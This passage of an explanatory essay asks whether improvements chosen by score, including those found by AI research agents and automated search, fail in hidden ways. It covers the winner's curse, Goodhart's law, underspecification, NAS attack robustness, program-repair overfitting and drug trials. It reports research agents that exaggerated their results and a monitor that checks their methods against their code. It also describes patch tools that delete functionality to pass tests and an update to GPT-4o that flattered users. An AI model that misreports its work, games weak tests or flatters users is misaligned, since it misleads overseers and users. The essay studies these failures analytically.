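Chen and colleagues took some precautions against false reports. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper on its method and the reasons for it, and could not change the paper after the result came in. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. These rules prevent an agent from making up a reason to fit its result, and from describing one method while running another. But an agent can sincerely give a wrong reason in advance and then get a good score because of something else in its code. The monitor would not catch this mistake. Finding it would require an ablation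 of the supposed cause.

### "Alien science"

So far, people have been able to work out what the agents did. They caught the exaggerations in the InnovationEval reports by carefully checking the code and transcripts. Anthropic worries that as agents improve, their ideas could become much harder to verify, or go wrong in ways that people would struggle to notice. It calls the result "alien science". Wen and colleagues expect such ideas to appear eventually if developers reward agents only for results. They write that science would then be "merely hill-climbing" and no longer a way to understand anything.

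They also report that the methods remain understandable for now, and that checking one takes them far less time than inventing it would have. Even a method they call alien is not very hard to follow. It looks at how the strong model represents each training example internally and checks, among other things, whether the teacher gave the same label to examples that the model represents similarly. It then trains on the half of the examples that fit best, and had a PGR of 0.75.

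Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, contains a blind search of its own. It makes random changes to the strong model's weights and moves towards those that make the model's answers more confident and consistent. For example, if the model prefers reply A to reply B, it should still prefer A when their order is reversed. A reader can see why consistency might be useful to reward, but this doesn't explain why the method recovers nearly all of the gap on these two models, or whether it would do so on others. "Understandable" here means that a person can follow the procedure and see some sense in it, which is far from being able to predict when it will fail.

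It is not yet clear whether the agents' methods are getting harder to follow. In the April study, the methods' complexity rose at first and then levelled off while the PGR kept rising. In the August study, for all ten faults, complexity rose throughout the search. The extra complexity may not have helped much, because the more complicated methods scored little better, and sometimes worse, than simpler ones from the same stage of a search. If that holds more widely, developers could insist on simpler methods and lose very little performance.

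Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to make their work understandable to people. But the InnovationEval reports were already detailed enough to sound convincing, so an agent that learned only to write more clearly could become better at misleading its readers. The training would need to reward agents for correctly identifying what caused a gain, and someone would have to run experiments to determine the cause.

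## Why might choosing by score let failures through?

An agent that retrains the same model until it gets a lucky score is cheating, but luck also contributes to the score when a team honestly tries a hundred different changes and keeps the best one. The effect of luck is easier to calculate than the other problems with choosing by score. A search can also damage something the score doesn't measure, pick a winner that does well only under the test conditions, or accumulate changes that interfere with one another.

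### The winner's curse

Suppose the lesion team tests 100 changes to its program. Their true effects on accuracy average zero and have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points, so most of them make almost no difference. The test adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The squares of these numbers, called variances, add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, so the measured gains have a standard deviation of √0.05, or about 0.224 points. If everything follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The winner therefore shows a gain of about

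2.5 × 0.224 ≈ 0.56 points

But only 0.01 of the 0.05, or one fifth, comes from real differences between the changes. So the winner's expected true gain is one fifth of its measured gain, or about 0.11 points. In roughly one search in nine, the winner is worse than the version the team started with.

More generally, if τ is the standard deviation of the true gains and σ that of the noise,

expected true gain = measured gain × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

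Trying more changes mostly increases the part of the winner's measured gain that comes from luck. With 1,000 candidates, the winner would have a measured gain of about 0.72 points and a true gain of about 0.14. The team would do better to keep to 100 candidates and halve the noise, which might take four times as many test photographs. The winner's measured gain would then be only 0.35 points, but its true gain would be about 0.18.

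Luck could also explain why combination 37 got 12 more photographs right than the old version. If all fifty combinations were exactly as good as the old version, and chance typically moved each score by five photographs, the highest-scoring combination would still get about 11 more right on average.

Gelman (2026) argues in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is that people expect too much of the option they chose, not that they chose the wrong one. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two errors. In the example with 100 changes, the winner's score exceeds its true gain by about 0.45 points. The best change on the list has a true gain of about 0.25 points, and the team loses about 0.14 points by missing it, a loss that decision theorists call regret. The team can reduce the first error by lowering its estimate of the winner's gain, but this won't help it find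 the better change. If it has tested every candidate equally thoroughly and knows nothing else about them, the top scorer is still its best choice.

That advice fails when some candidates have had less testing than others. Suppose one change shows a gain of 0.6 points on a quick test with noise of 0.4, and another shows 0.2 points on a long test with noise of 0.1. By the formula, the first has an expected true gain of about 0.04 points and the second 0.1. A search that ranked them by raw score would keep the first, despite its lower expected gain.

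The formula also assumes that true gains follow a bell curve, which they often don't. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) examined 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Correcting the first results with one formula of this kind brought them about 12% closer to the repeat results on average. But it reduced the estimates for some winners too much, because a few changes really did have large effects. A method that corrects extreme results less brought the estimates 21% closer.

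The winner's curse usually causes disappointment rather than a hidden failure, since a change that gains 0.11 points is still an improvement. But it matters to an overseer who accepts some risk for an apparent gain of 0.56 points and would have refused it for 0.11. A held-out test gives her an unbiased estimate of the gain even if no one can explain the change.

### Traits the score leaves out

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) quote both in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* and show that how badly a measure fails depends on the kind of errors it contains.

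Consider a trait that the lesion team doesn't measure, such as how well the program handles photographs taken in poor light. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and this trait across the candidates, which runs from −1 to 1. If the two are jointly normal, and the winner's score is i standard deviations above average, then the winner's trait differs from the average by

ρ × i standard deviations

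on average. The best of 100 has an i of about 2.5. If ρ is −0.2, the trait falls by half a standard deviation. If ρ is zero the trait doesn't move, and if ρ is 0.2 it improves by half a standard deviation, although nobody was trying to improve it.

Whether choosing by score systematically harms a trait depends on the sign of ρ. To estimate ρ, the team has to measure the trait in many candidates, not only in the winner, because even with ρ at −0.2, about three winners in ten will be better than average in poor light. If the team measures fifty candidates, its estimate will typically be off by about 0.14, so it could easily mistake −0.2 for zero.

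Even if the correlation is zero, choosing by score can make the system less safe, because the formula compares the winner with the average candidate, not with the version now in use. If engineers have carefully adjusted the current version to work in poor light, most random changes will make it worse there, and the winner will probably be worse too.

Small losses can add up. If every round produces new candidates with the same spread around the last winner, ten rounds at ρ = −0.2 lower the trait by five standard deviations. Dairy cows lost fertility in a similar way during decades of selection for milk.

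Some researchers expect the harm to be much worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that if a score omits features that matter, optimisation will cause "arbitrarily large degradation" of those features for a tiny gain in score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) credits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with a related 2020 result, which gives conditions that make every score that omits one attribute catastrophic. Their model assumes limited resources, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. A team that still has easy improvements to make is less likely to face this trade-off. For example, fixing a bug in how the program reads image files may raise accuracy in both good and poor light. Once the easy gains have gone, further gains are more likely to make something else worse, so a correlation that was positive early in a search can turn negative later.

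The correlation can also mislead if the team measures it before the search begins. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned score that favours long answers. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, but a search that uses this score can produce answers that are longer without being more informative.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model had done well on most of the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. One of the new training signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes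 favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had a sensible reason to use these ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so this was not purely blind search. The company began withdrawing the update three days after release.

### Rare faults and extreme scores

A correlation mostly describes ordinary candidates. It says little about a catastrophic fault that affects one candidate in a thousand.

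*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model has three possible answers to a question. It gives two of them 49% of the time each, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. It gives the third only 2% of the time, and its quality is 0.4. The score is positively correlated with quality, but a flaw in it gives the rare answer the highest score of the three. Someone who takes one answer at random gets the bad one 2% of the time. Someone who asks 100 times and keeps the top scorer gets the bad one whenever it comes up at all, which has a probability of

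1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

However, selection can only make a fault so much more likely. If a share p of candidates has some fault, the best of n has it with a probability of at most n × p, because the winner can only have the fault if at least one of the n does. Choosing the best of 100 can therefore turn a one-in-a-million fault into a one-in-10,000 fault at worst, and only if the fault helps the score. This limit may not be reassuring if the fault could kill people, or if a program tests millions of candidates. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that, for a broad class of scores, keeping the best of n answers from a language model avoids the most severe form of Goodhart's law, which can occur when developers train a model on the score itself.

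The size of the largest errors matters as well. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the score as the true goal plus an error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the error to be related. If both follow bell curves, then for each extra point of score at the top of the range, the goal rises on average by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be large when the goal is low. The winner's curse example has a = 0.01, b = 0.04 and c = 0, which gives one fifth again. If c were −0.015, each extra point of score would come with a loss of a quarter of a point in the goal. This reversal can happen only if the error varies more than the goal, so a reasonably accurate score is safe as long as the bell curves hold.

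Choosing by score is much less safe if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than in a bell curve. The very highest scores then come mainly from errors. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for bell curves, a score that has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal remains a useful guide until the team picks only about the top one in 50 billion. They suggest that if the same score had heavy-tailed errors, being any choosier than the top 14% could be counterproductive.

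These results are about idealised distributions, and a team seldom knows which kind of error its score makes. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a direct check that compares how candidates rank by score with how good they really are, focusing on the top of the list. But someone has to judge the true quality of those candidates first.

### Winners that depend on the test conditions

A large, carefully held-out test can still fail to distinguish a program that will work elsewhere from one that won't. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Such models may behave very differently from one another on other data.

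The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. The copies' accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

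The same thing happened with medical images. Ten versions of a program that looks for diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. The researchers also trained ten versions of a program that classifies skin conditions, and their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. For one skin type, the variation was probably greater than chance would produce, though the researchers describe this result as exploratory.

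The ρ in the earlier formula was close to zero in many of these tests, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score neither favoured nor screened out copies that fail on pixelated photographs. A team that runs the extra test can therefore often choose a more robust copy while losing almost no ordinary accuracy. Underspecification has little to do with whether someone can explain an improvement. A team that understood perfectly why it had lowered the learning rate would still get a different network from each seed.

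Choosing by score does more harm when the fault improves the score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, a classifier that used them would do better on the test. A more thorough search using the same photographs would favour such classifiers, although the marks would usually be missing when a doctor needed to use one.

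### Tuned for the expected shocks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle use a simple model of a forest to show how a system can become fragile because someone has tuned it well. Each square of a grid is either empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on one square, more often near one corner than elsewhere. If it hits a tree, that tree and every tree connected to it burn. The score is the average share of squares that still hold trees after the spark. Planting trees more densely can raise the score but also makes fires larger, so a high-scoring forest has lines of empty squares as firebreaks.

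The best arrangements have small patches where sparks are common and very large ones where sparks are rare. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) show that the ideal area of a patch in two dimensions is proportional to the local probability of a spark raised to the power −2/3, so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches are 100 times larger. These arrangements work well until sparks begin to land evenly across the forest and often hit the huge patches. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through.

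Carlson and Doyle call this highly optimized tolerance. The system copes very well with the shocks it was tuned for but is extremely sensitive to others, much as Thompson's circuit depended on its own chip. They designed some forests by calculating the best positions for straight firebreaks. They built others by adding trees one at a time, each where it raised the expected score most, a process they compare to natural selection. Both methods led to the same combination of small and large patches. The weakness therefore comes from tuning the forest to one pattern of sparks, and knowing what a firebreak does doesn't prevent it.

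Carlson and Doyle stress that the model is not a realistic picture of any forest. Changing the score can also reduce the weakness with little loss of yield. Newman and colleagues made large fires count for more than their share of the lost trees. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger penalty, and the risk of losing the whole forest disappeared. They suspect, but did not test, that the smaller patches would also help if a firebreak failed or the sparks moved. A blind search can use a cautious score like this as easily as an engineer can, but someone has to build the caution into the score.

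### Changes that interact

Twenty changes form 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, so no team can test them all. In machine learning, changes often affect one another. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues call this the principle that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When developers add or remove an input, training may change how the model uses all the others. Changing the hyperparameters or the training data may have the same effect.

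Suppose a model relies on a measurement that always reads slightly too high, and training has adjusted the model to compensate. If another team fixes the measurement, the model's predictions get worse. Teams sometimes build a second model to correct the first model's mistakes, and a third to correct the second's. Eventually they may be unable to improve any one model without making the whole system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an "improvement deadlock".

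A search avoids part of this problem if it tests each change on top of all the changes it has already kept. The team doesn't need to test the other million combinations because it won't use them. Interactions are more likely to go unnoticed when a team tests changes separately and merges them afterwards, or when the interactions affect a trait the score doesn't measure. Both happened with OpenAI's April update. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI evaluated the merged model but did not test it for sycophancy.

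Zittrain says people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer before they have an explanation for it. For example, chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. The debt can be well worth taking on, but Zittrain thinks the risks grow as unexplained answers accumulate. Each new drug with an unknown mechanism might interact badly with any of the others, and doctors often discover these interactions only after the drugs are on sale.

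Explanations probably help more here than against luck or underspecification, where further tests would help just as much. An engineer who knows that a setting compensates for a faulty measurement will remove it when someone repairs the measurement. If she knows only that the setting once raised the score, she can't tell when it is no longer needed. But Sculley and colleagues draw on engineering experience, not on a count of failures in explained and unexplained systems.

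### Designers choose by score too

An engineer who understands every option still has to choose one, and she usually picks the one with the highest estimated value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the winner's curse in decision analysis, where people estimate each option's value by careful reasoning. Those estimates contain errors, as test scores do.

Designers often compare fewer options, which reduces the effect. The best of three candidates is on average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100. If ρ is −0.2, an unscored trait falls by 0.17 standard deviations instead of 0.5. But an engineer who rejected 97 ideas on paper before building three has already chosen among 100. She ranked them by how well her theory predicted they would perform, so traits the theory leaves out can get worse just as unscored traits do.

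A theory can also make a measured gain more believable. Suppose the lesion team had good reason before the test to expect a change to gain 0.2 points, give or take 0.1, and the test then showed a gain of 0.56. The team should expect a true gain of 0.2 + (0.56 − 0.2)/5, or about 0.27 points, instead of 0.11. But if the theory is worthless, the team will expect more than twice the gain it is likely to get.

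Theories also influence where people look for faults. The students who inherited a theory about a wheel's inertia learned less about its centre of mass, and maize breeders knew exactly why Texas cytoplasm saved them money. Engineers can also understand each change and still fail to foresee how the changes will interact. Zittrain describes how Boeing gave the 737 Max more powerful engines, which tended to push the nose up, and then added software to push it back down. Both changes had clear reasons, but the software could act on wrong sensor readings, and two of the aircraft crashed.

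People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the April update, but some expert testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. Others said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. A team that knows it can't explain a change might test it more widely than a team that thinks it can, but people can also ignore their doubts when the score is good.

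## Do unexplained improvements fail more often than explained ones?

OpenAI had sensible reasons for the changes in its April update, but the update went wrong. Developers still use Shazeer's gated layers, although he could offer no reason for them. Single cases like these can support either side. Nobody seems to have done the ideal study, which would collect a few hundred changes with the same measured gain, all chosen by the same tests from the same number of candidates. Half of the changes would have a sound explanation and half would have none, and the researchers would count how many in each half later failed.

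Researchers have instead made rougher comparisons between networks found by automated search and those designed by hand, between machine-written and human-written patches, and between drugs with and without a well-supported mechanism. In each comparison the two groups also differ in other ways, so the results depend heavily on what the study held constant.

### Attacks on searched networks

In 2021, Pang and colleagues tested whether networks found by neural architecture search (NAS) are easier to attack than hand-designed ones. They compared ten NAS networks with seven hand-designed networks that had the same training settings and similar accuracy on CIFAR-10.

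The main attack uses gradients to find changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for a person to notice but lead the network to a chosen wrong answer. Against the searched networks, it worked more than 90% of the time when the wrong answer was the class the network had ranked second, and more than 75% when it was the class ranked last. The attack succeeded less often against the hand-designed networks at every strength, although the gap narrowed as it became strong enough to beat almost any network.

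The searched networks also tended to fail on the same pictures. More than 300 of 1,000 photographs led to successful attacks on seven searched networks, while fewer than ten led to successful attacks on seven hand-designed networks. A company that ran several searched networks side by side, hoping that one would catch another's mistakes, would have gained little, much like the farmers who planted several maize hybrids with the same cytoplasm.

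The other attacks gave broadly similar results. When the researchers randomly relabelled 20% of the training photographs in a 100-class dataset, the searched networks lost about four percentage points more accuracy than the hand-designed ones. Attackers could also generally work out more easily whether a given picture had been in a searched network's training data.

Pang and colleagues argue that the weakness arises because most NAS methods save time by judging candidates early in training, which favours networks that learn quickly. In such a network, the error changes smoothly as the weights change, and the gradients differ little between photographs. These properties make the network easier to train but also make its gradients more useful to an attacker.

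To check this, the researchers altered a network found by DARTS. They made its structure deeper and replaced links that pass their input through unchanged with convolutions. The success rate of the harder version of the attack fell from 86.7% to 65.6%. So the explanation is probably right in part, but the altered network was still easy to attack, and corrupted training data harmed it more than it harmed the original.

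### The search or the search space?

The searched networks differ from the hand-designed ones in two ways. A program chose them by score, and it chose them from a search space with its own building blocks. The network that the researchers drew at random from this space helps to separate the two differences, because it was not chosen by score. Pang and colleagues name this random network as an exception to the pattern of shared weakness in two of the attacks, including one that plants a secret trigger in the network, which points to the search rather than the building blocks as the cause in those cases. They mention no such exception for the main attack.

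Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, give numbers for a similar comparison. They tested five hand-designed networks, three that NAS methods found in the DARTS search space, and four random networks from the same space. The averages on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Networks | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 94.3% | 23.6% |
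| Random, from the DARTS space | 95.6% | 14.5% |
| Searched, from the DARTS space | 97.1% | 8.7% |

The searched networks scored about 15 points lower under attack than the hand-designed ones. The random networks, which nobody had selected by score, fell in between, about nine points below the hand-designed networks and about six above the searched ones. This split is very approximate because there were only four random networks and their results varied a lot.

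Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that the search space is not the source of the weakness. Their evidence is that several small random networks working together reached 21.7% under attack. But single random networks did worse on average than even the weakest hand-designed one, so the search space probably contributes to the weakness.

The table also shows that the more accurate a group was on ordinary photographs, the worse it did under attack, so the difference might partly reflect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This study didn't hold training constant either, since the researchers used networks already trained by others wherever they could.

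On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the advantage of hand design largely disappears. Two hand-designed DenseNet networks did well under attack, scoring 6.9% and 10.5%. The other three hand-designed networks scored between 1.6% and 4.7%, while six searched networks scored between 2.9% and 6.5%. The best result, 17%, came from a version of EfficientNet that people had enlarged from a searched network, using settings found by grid search.

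Later work suggests that the searches went wrong because they scored networks on ordinary accuracy. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) tested all 6,466 distinct structures in one search space against attacks and corrupted images. When the researchers searched for accuracy under attack instead, they found more resistant networks. *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that RobNets, a family of networks another team found by searching for robustness, resist attack better than some hand-designed networks. These searches needed only a way to measure resistance, not an explanation of what made a network resistant.

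The hand-designed networks were not explained improvements either. Devaguptapu and colleagues write that experts typically design networks in an "ad-hoc, trial-and-error fashion". The studies therefore compare trial and error by people over years with trial and error by a program over days. They are too dated to be a guide to current models, but they show how a search can damage a trait by saving time on its trials.

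### Students and machines fixing the same bugs

Program repair allows a closer comparison, because people and machines can work on the same bugs with the same tests. A repair tool tries changes to a faulty program until one of them, called a patch, makes it pass all the tests. The tools of the 2010s produced patches without explaining what had been wrong.

*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested two such tools on 778 faulty programs that students had submitted as homework. One tool, GenProg, used a genetic algorithm, and the other tried random single edits. Both used tests written by the course instructor. The students had used the same tests to fix their own programs, but saw only how many they had passed. The researchers then ran a second set of tests on all the patches.

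The median machine patch passed all of the instructor's tests but only 75% of the held-out ones. The students' patches also failed many held-out tests, and the difference between students and machines was not statistically significant. This is the closest thing to a fair comparison in the literature.

But the students were beginners, and the instructor's own solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long. It is also unclear how well the students understood their patches. Smith and colleagues say beginners use anything from structured reasoning to random search.

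One of the assignments was to write a function that returns the middle of three numbers. A student's version worked in most cases but sometimes returned nothing. GenProg moved part of a condition, and the new version passed all six required tests. But given 6, 2 and 8, it returned 8, while the student's version had correctly returned 6. In general, when a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to fix it.

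The choice of tests had a large effect on the results. In this example, GenProg used tests generated by another program, many of which used the same number twice. Patches did much worse when the researchers repaired programs with the generated tests and held out the instructor's tests than when they did the reverse. Patches also improved when the tools had more of the instructor's tests.

### Patches that delete the problem

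Results on large, real programs were much worse. GenProg's developers had reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in such programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches and found that for 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the right output even on the tests used to choose it. Some of those tests checked only that the program had finished without signalling an error, so a program that printed the wrong output could pass.

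Qi and colleagues found that GenProg had correctly repaired only two of the 105 defects. Of the 110 GenProg patches that actually passed the tests, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program's functionality. Some patches removed important checks or opened new security holes. The researchers then built Kali, a tool that could do little except delete code, and it correctly repaired three defects.

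The patches written by the programs' own developers were typically correct. This is the best evidence that people who understand a program avoid failures that a blind search lets through, because the developers had the same weak tests and did not respond by deleting features. But the comparison favors the developers, because the defects came from changes they had already made and kept, so it leaves out their abandoned attempts.

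When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with stronger tests that exposed the faults in its earlier patches, it found no patches at all, probably because its search space contained very few correct repairs. Prophet, a tool that had learned from successful human patches which kinds of change to prefer, correctly repaired 14 of the same defects. This training gave it useful information about what good repairs look like, though less than an explanation.

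Other repair tools use logic to work out what value part of the program must take for every test to pass, and then construct code that produces it. Le, Thung and colleagues found that these tools also overfit, meaning their patches pass the tests they were built from but fail others. Such a tool can produce a rigorous explanation of why its patch passes the tests, but the explanation covers only the tested cases.

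### Patches written by AI agents

Developers now give this kind of work to language-model agents, which can read the surrounding code and usually give a reason for their changes. A common benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, with tests for each.

An audit by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describes an experiment with 449 similar tasks. Two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, wrote patches and checked them against tests that another program had generated. Of the patches that passed these tests, 21.8% of Claude's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the held-out tests. After the models revised their patches in response to the test results, these shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9%.

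After the revisions, the two models together had 17 more patches that passed both sets of tests and 27 more that passed only the generated tests, so the revisions added more false successes than real ones.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

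Some of those patches did not fix the problem, or broke something else. Others were only untidy or did not follow the project's conventions, which is not a hidden failure. METR also warns that the comparison is unequal because the models had a single attempt, whereas people usually revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. The most recent model in the study dates from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

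Stricter tests give a lower estimate of the failures. *SWE-ABS* (Wu et al., 2026) reports that harder tests added to the benchmark rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, about one in five. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

The stricter tests are sometimes wrong too. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) re-examined 90 patches to the web framework Django. Of the 60 patches that the stricter tests had rejected, eight were correct. Most of those eight had been rejected because a test required a detail, such as a particular name, that the problem description never mentioned. Of the 30 patches that the tests had accepted, three were wrong. Most of the rejected patches in this sample were therefore faulty.

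Even careful readers sometimes cannot tell whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study that tested AI patches against the developers' own to find inputs on which the two behaved differently. People then inspected 77 of the suspicious patches. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do.

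These studies found that passing a test overstates the quality of a patch in about a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the judge. They did not sort patches by whether anyone could explain them.

### Gains that survived new data

Two large studies from 2019 found that gains from changes chosen by score usually persisted on new data. We would expect the gains to disappear if choosing by score mostly picked out lucky or fragile changes.

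For almost a decade, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Benjamin Recht, one of the two critics in the alchemy dispute, and three colleagues built new test sets by closely following the original procedures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell on the new sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, but the models stayed in almost the same order. A one-point gain on the old photographs corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new ones.

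Those gains were real, even though developers had made them through years of trial and error, often without knowing why a change helped. The researchers think accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because people had used the old ones too often.

Contests on the website Kaggle offer a similar test. Entrants submit predictions as often as the rules allow and see their score on one part of the test data, but their score on a separate part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

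Both studies change only the test data, so they are good evidence about whether the original results were due to luck. But the new data were of the same kind as the old. The fifty image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained would easily have passed such a check, yet their accuracy on pixelated photographs varied widely.

### Gains that did not carry over

A gain can also disappear when someone tries the change in another codebase or on a larger model. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested many published changes to the Transformer in one shared setting. Most made no meaningful difference, and those that helped were mostly either minor or developed in the codebase used for the tests. The researchers suspect that the original gains depended on details of the code.

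Shazeer's gated layers were among the changes that still helped, so a change with no explanation had held up better than many whose inventors had offered one. This was not a very independent test, because Shazeer had developed the layers in the same codebase and co-wrote the new study.

Kaiyue Wen and three colleagues (2025) did something similar for optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The standard optimiser is AdamW, a version of Adam. Inventors of alternatives had claimed that theirs trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The researchers compared ten alternatives with AdamW after carefully tuning each one's hyperparameters. The best were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

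Earlier researchers had often tuned their own optimiser well and AdamW badly, and having a theory does not prevent that. Several of the disappointing optimisers had come with a mathematical argument for why they should be faster. But people designed the fastest ones, including Muon and SOAP, partly from theory, while Lion, which was found by an automated search over programs, did about as well as AdamW. This is weak evidence in favour of design, because it includes only one optimiser found by search.

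### Does a known mechanism protect patients?

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Because an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already diminished on one of the drugs, then randomly assigned them to keep taking it or to take a placebo.

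Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had the effect expected from the theory, but they also more than doubled the death rate. They could themselves cause dangerous rhythms in a damaged heart.

The trial shows that a plausible mechanism can make people trust the wrong score. Doctors could count extra heartbeats within days, and the theory gave them a reason to treat the count as a stand-in for survival. But the trial compared drugs with a placebo, so it can't show whether explained drugs fail more or less often than unexplained ones.

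Someone who values explanation could rightly reply that the cardiologists never had mechanistic understanding, since they could not predict when the drugs would do harm. But they learned this only from the trial, and until then their explanation looked good. Someone approving a drug can ask how strong the evidence for a mechanism is, but can't check whether the mechanism leaves out something nobody has thought of.

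Drugs seem more likely to succeed when there is stronger evidence for their mechanism. If people who inherit a less active version of a protein are less likely to get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the protein may well prevent or treat the disease. Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug programmes with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first trials in people to approval. The advantage was greater when researchers were more confident that they had identified the right gene.

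If 10% of unsupported programmes succeed, this means 26% of supported ones do, and nearly three quarters of those still fail. The comparison was also not randomised, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the diseases they target.

The finding is also less direct than it looks, because most modern drug programmes start from some idea about a mechanism. The study therefore mainly compares well-supported explanations with weaker ones. Genetic evidence is also a kind of test, since it can show that changing a protein changes a disease in living people, even if nobody knows the steps in between. And when a drug fails in a trial, the trial has revealed the problem, so the failure is not hidden.

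Drugs withdrawn after approval are much closer to hidden failures. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) identified 462 medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013 because of harmful effects, most often liver damage. No study seems to have compared withdrawal rates between drugs with known mechanisms and drugs with unknown ones.

Even if someone did the count, it would be hard to interpret. Many drugs with unknown mechanisms are old, and the dangerous ones among them may have left the market long ago, which would make the remaining ones look safe. Explained drugs would also look safe, because researchers keep studying drugs that stay in use and so have more time to work out how the safe ones work.

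### What else differs between the groups

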